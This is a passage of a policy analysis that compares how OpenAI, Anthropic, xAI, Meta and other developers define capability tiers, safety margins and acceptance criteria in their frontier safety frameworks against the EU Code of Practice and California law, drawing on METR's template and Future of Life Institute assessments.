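OpenAI calls its Frontier Governance Framework the "publicly available summary" of the Framework it maintains under the Code. The same document serves as its framework under the California law. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains in force, and the company describes it as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

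The summary sets out three tiers for each of cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and loss of control. In the chemical and biological category, a Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, given the right equipment, can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

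OpenAI measures a Tier 2 model's help relative to the tools available in 2021. This is sensible because the baseline stays fixed. If a company compared its model with whatever was on the market at the time, each release would make the next one look less dangerous, and the industry could become much riskier without any single model exceeding the threshold.

**Measurability.** The tiers describe capabilities, as the Code requires, but they use terms such as "meaningful" and "substantial" that do not identify a test result. OpenAI says it runs evaluations before release and has decided in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a new tier, but it does not publish those scores. The scores alone do not determine the final decision, which is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. This is reasonable given how unreliable single tests are.

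**A tier not yet reached.** The framework does not state which tiers OpenAI's models have reached. OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, instead report levels under the older Preparedness Framework. That framework has two thresholds, High for capabilities that make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous and Critical for those that open up new ones. They closely resemble Tier 2 and Tier 3. According to the Future of Life Institute, the GPT-5 system card reported that GPT-5-Thinking had reached High, which suggests that the model was roughly at Tier 2 for at least one risk. The distance to Tier 3 matters most for cyber offence. Tier 3 includes a model that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, and in 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face. That attack does not show that a model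 has reached Tier 3, but if OpenAI concluded that one had, it would need to define a fourth tier.

**Safety margin.** OpenAI's one example of a margin is that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats one-time test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and techniques may draw out more. These practices allow for weak testing and later improvements, but the passage on margins has no allowance for safeguards that fail, the third kind of uncertainty that the Code names.

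As the Code requires for Model Reports, OpenAI promises to document why each model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. The framework does not explain why the tiers are set where they are, or which safeguards belong to which tier. The Preparedness Framework covers safeguards and, as the Future of Life Institute notes, requires security controls and protection against misuse for models at its High level.

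OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. It writes that its approach is "exploratory" and that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it. This argument has some merit, because a message that manipulates voters may look harmless on its own, and the harm may come from thousands of coordinated accounts. But monitoring is a way to reduce the risk, and a company that relies on it still has to decide how much manipulation would lead it to restrict the model. Measure 4.1 requires tiers for this risk too.

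OpenAI's stopping rule is clearer for release than for development. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added sufficient safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use (where applicable)". This suggests that OpenAI would also halt development if the risk were unacceptable, but the framework does not commit it to this. The framework mainly applies to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use in only some cases.

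### Anthropic's two frameworks, and the missing European one

When Anthropic announced its support for the Code, it described the Code's mandatory frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its compliance document for the California law "and other regulatory requirements", presumably including the Code. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it rewrote in February, is now expressly voluntary.

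The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research (Anthropic, 2026). The compliance framework's tiers also cover cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Anyone who checked only the better-known policy against the Code would therefore conclude that Anthropic had no criteria for two of the four specified risks.

The separation lets a company promise more in a voluntary policy without giving a regulator grounds to enforce the extra promises. But the voluntary policy can also be looser, and readers have to work out which document controls a release. Anthropic acknowledges that its voluntary policy may go beyond legal requirements or otherwise differ from them.

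None of the three companies lists a systemic risk beyond the four that the Code specifies. xAI notes that harms may affect fundamental rights, and Anthropic studies discrimination outside its two frameworks, but neither treats discrimination as a systemic risk with its own criteria. Civil society groups feared this outcome when the chairs left each company to identify these risks itself. The companies may have good reasons for their conclusion, but they do not give them in these documents.

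Mistral AI, the best-known European developer among the signatories, is not known to have published a framework. It could have given one to the AI Office without publishing a summary, or it may not need one, since the duty applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. For now, the public evidence on acceptance criteria comes entirely from American companies.

### Outside comparisons with the Code

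The Future of Life Institute made the most direct comparison of company frameworks with the final Code, in November 2025. It covered eight companies, setting their published frameworks next to a paraphrase of the Code's measures and describing how closely each framework matched. It found no public framework for three of the companies, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly described their capability thresholds in words and gave little or no explanation of how they had set them. Anthropic had admitted to being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". xAI had numerical thresholds but had not tied them to particular threats or safeguards.

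Meta's framework tied its thresholds most directly to decisions. Meta could release a model with moderate risk but not one with high risk, and it would stop development if the risk was critical. Meta has not signed the Code, yet its 2025 framework had the kind of red line that the third draft required and the final text dropped. The definition of "critical" weakened that line by requiring that the model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta could have argued that a rival's model already offered the same help, an argument that OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline rules out.

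The comparison is useful but has two flaws. The institute paraphrases Measure 4.1 as requiring measurable thresholds for every identified risk, although the Code lets companies use other criteria for risks outside the specified four if tiers are unsuitable. The institute also examined frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic had written before the final Code came out, and both companies have since produced separate documents for regulators.

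The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. It adds that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Four weeks after that cutoff, xAI removed its numerical thresholds, so the finding about thresholds is now more accurate.

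Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected passages from companies' public documents that were relevant to each measure in the safety commitments of the Code's third draft. These passages show where companies already had relevant practices, but they are not evidence that the practices are good enough. The report came out a day after the final Code, so it does not cover the changes to the acceptance criteria in the final text.

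### What a fuller answer would contain

METR's template shows how much more a company could publish. Its entry for chemical and biological weapons contains the following:

1. **The tier.** The model gives expert-level guidance that significantly raises a non-expert's chance of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people.
2. **How to measure it.** METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it scores about as well on biological proxy tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those 2025 models had taken precautions because they could be this dangerous. Better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, could overturn the presumption.
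3. **Safeguards for each stage.** Before developing such a model, the company needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing it. Before release, it needs identity checks for advanced functions, monitoring, reliable refusals, and filters on inputs and outputs. It would not release the model's weights for anyone to download.
4. **A test of the safeguards.** Thousands of hours of deliberate attacks must fail to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that defeats the safeguards across the board.
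5. **The next tier.** A company whose models have already reached this tier must add a higher one. METR suggests a model that could bring experts up to the level of a leading state weapons programme.

An outsider could check much of this. If OpenAI published the same details for its Tier 2, a researcher could run the proxy tests, compare the result with the stated level, and ask whether the promised safeguards were in place.

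A weakness of the measurement step is that it relies on other companies' judgements. If those developers were too cautious in 2025, the tier is too low, and if their tests missed something, it is too high. But a reference point taken from other companies is better than an unpublished one, and it lets readers compare companies.

METR's August template also leaves out the hardest part of the argument. It explains why each tier matters, but a company would still have to estimate how much harm could occur even with the safeguards working as tested, allowing for their failure, and explain why that amount is tolerable. No published framework does this for any of the four specified risks as a whole.

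In its November 2025 revision, METR added a key showing which passages derive from the Code, which from California's law, and which from neither. METR's examples of methods and best practices derive from neither, so a company that omits one does not necessarily fall short of the Code. METR reads Measure 1.1 as requiring a Framework to describe how the company will carry out Commitments 2 to 6, including how it will determine whether systemic risks are acceptable.

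The revision is also more specific about when to test. It proposes lighter evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, after each later phase of training, and before the company gives a model new tools or uses it for important internal work. OpenAI's examples of trigger points are releasing an updated model and having reason to believe a model's risks have changed. A company that tested only at those points could miss a dangerous capability that emerged during training.

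### What the public cannot see

A gap in a public framework does not prove a breach, because the AI Office receives the unredacted Framework and the Model Reports. OpenAI may have given the Office its pass marks, the safeguards for each tier and its estimates of when it will reach higher tiers. OpenAI is less likely to have given the Office a tier for manipulation, since it says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach. xAI does not call its document a summary, but it may also have sent the Office a fuller version.

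Security is a good reason for companies to withhold some details. The Future of Life Institute noted that Meta withheld its detailed account of how attackers could carry out each threat scenario for this reason. The reason applies much less to the number of tiers, the size of a safety margin or the score at which stronger safeguards begin. Publishing these would help critics considerably and rivals slightly, but would rarely help someone build a weapon.

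Model Reports, which contain the justification for accepting a particular model's risks, are even harder to assess from outside. The best public substitutes are system cards and Anthropic's Risk Reports. Companies used to publish system cards by choice, but Anthropic wrote that California's law makes this type of transparency mandatory from 1 January 2026 for developers of the most powerful systems. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains whether it will continue development and deployment in light of the risks. Outside reviewers examine these reports. They are probably the closest public equivalent to the justification that the Code requires, but Anthropic chooses what to include.

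Much of what the public can read of providers' criteria may be available because of California law, which requires large developers to publish a framework. The Code requires published summaries only where necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic each use one document for both the Code and the California law, so the framework they use for the Code is public too.

Changes to the criteria are also hard to follow. OpenAI promises to publish material updates to its framework within 30 days, with reasons. But xAI has issued three versions in ten months, and the latest does not explain why xAI removed the two numerical limits. The Code requires a changelog that explains such changes, so the AI Office should have xAI's reasons even though the public does not.
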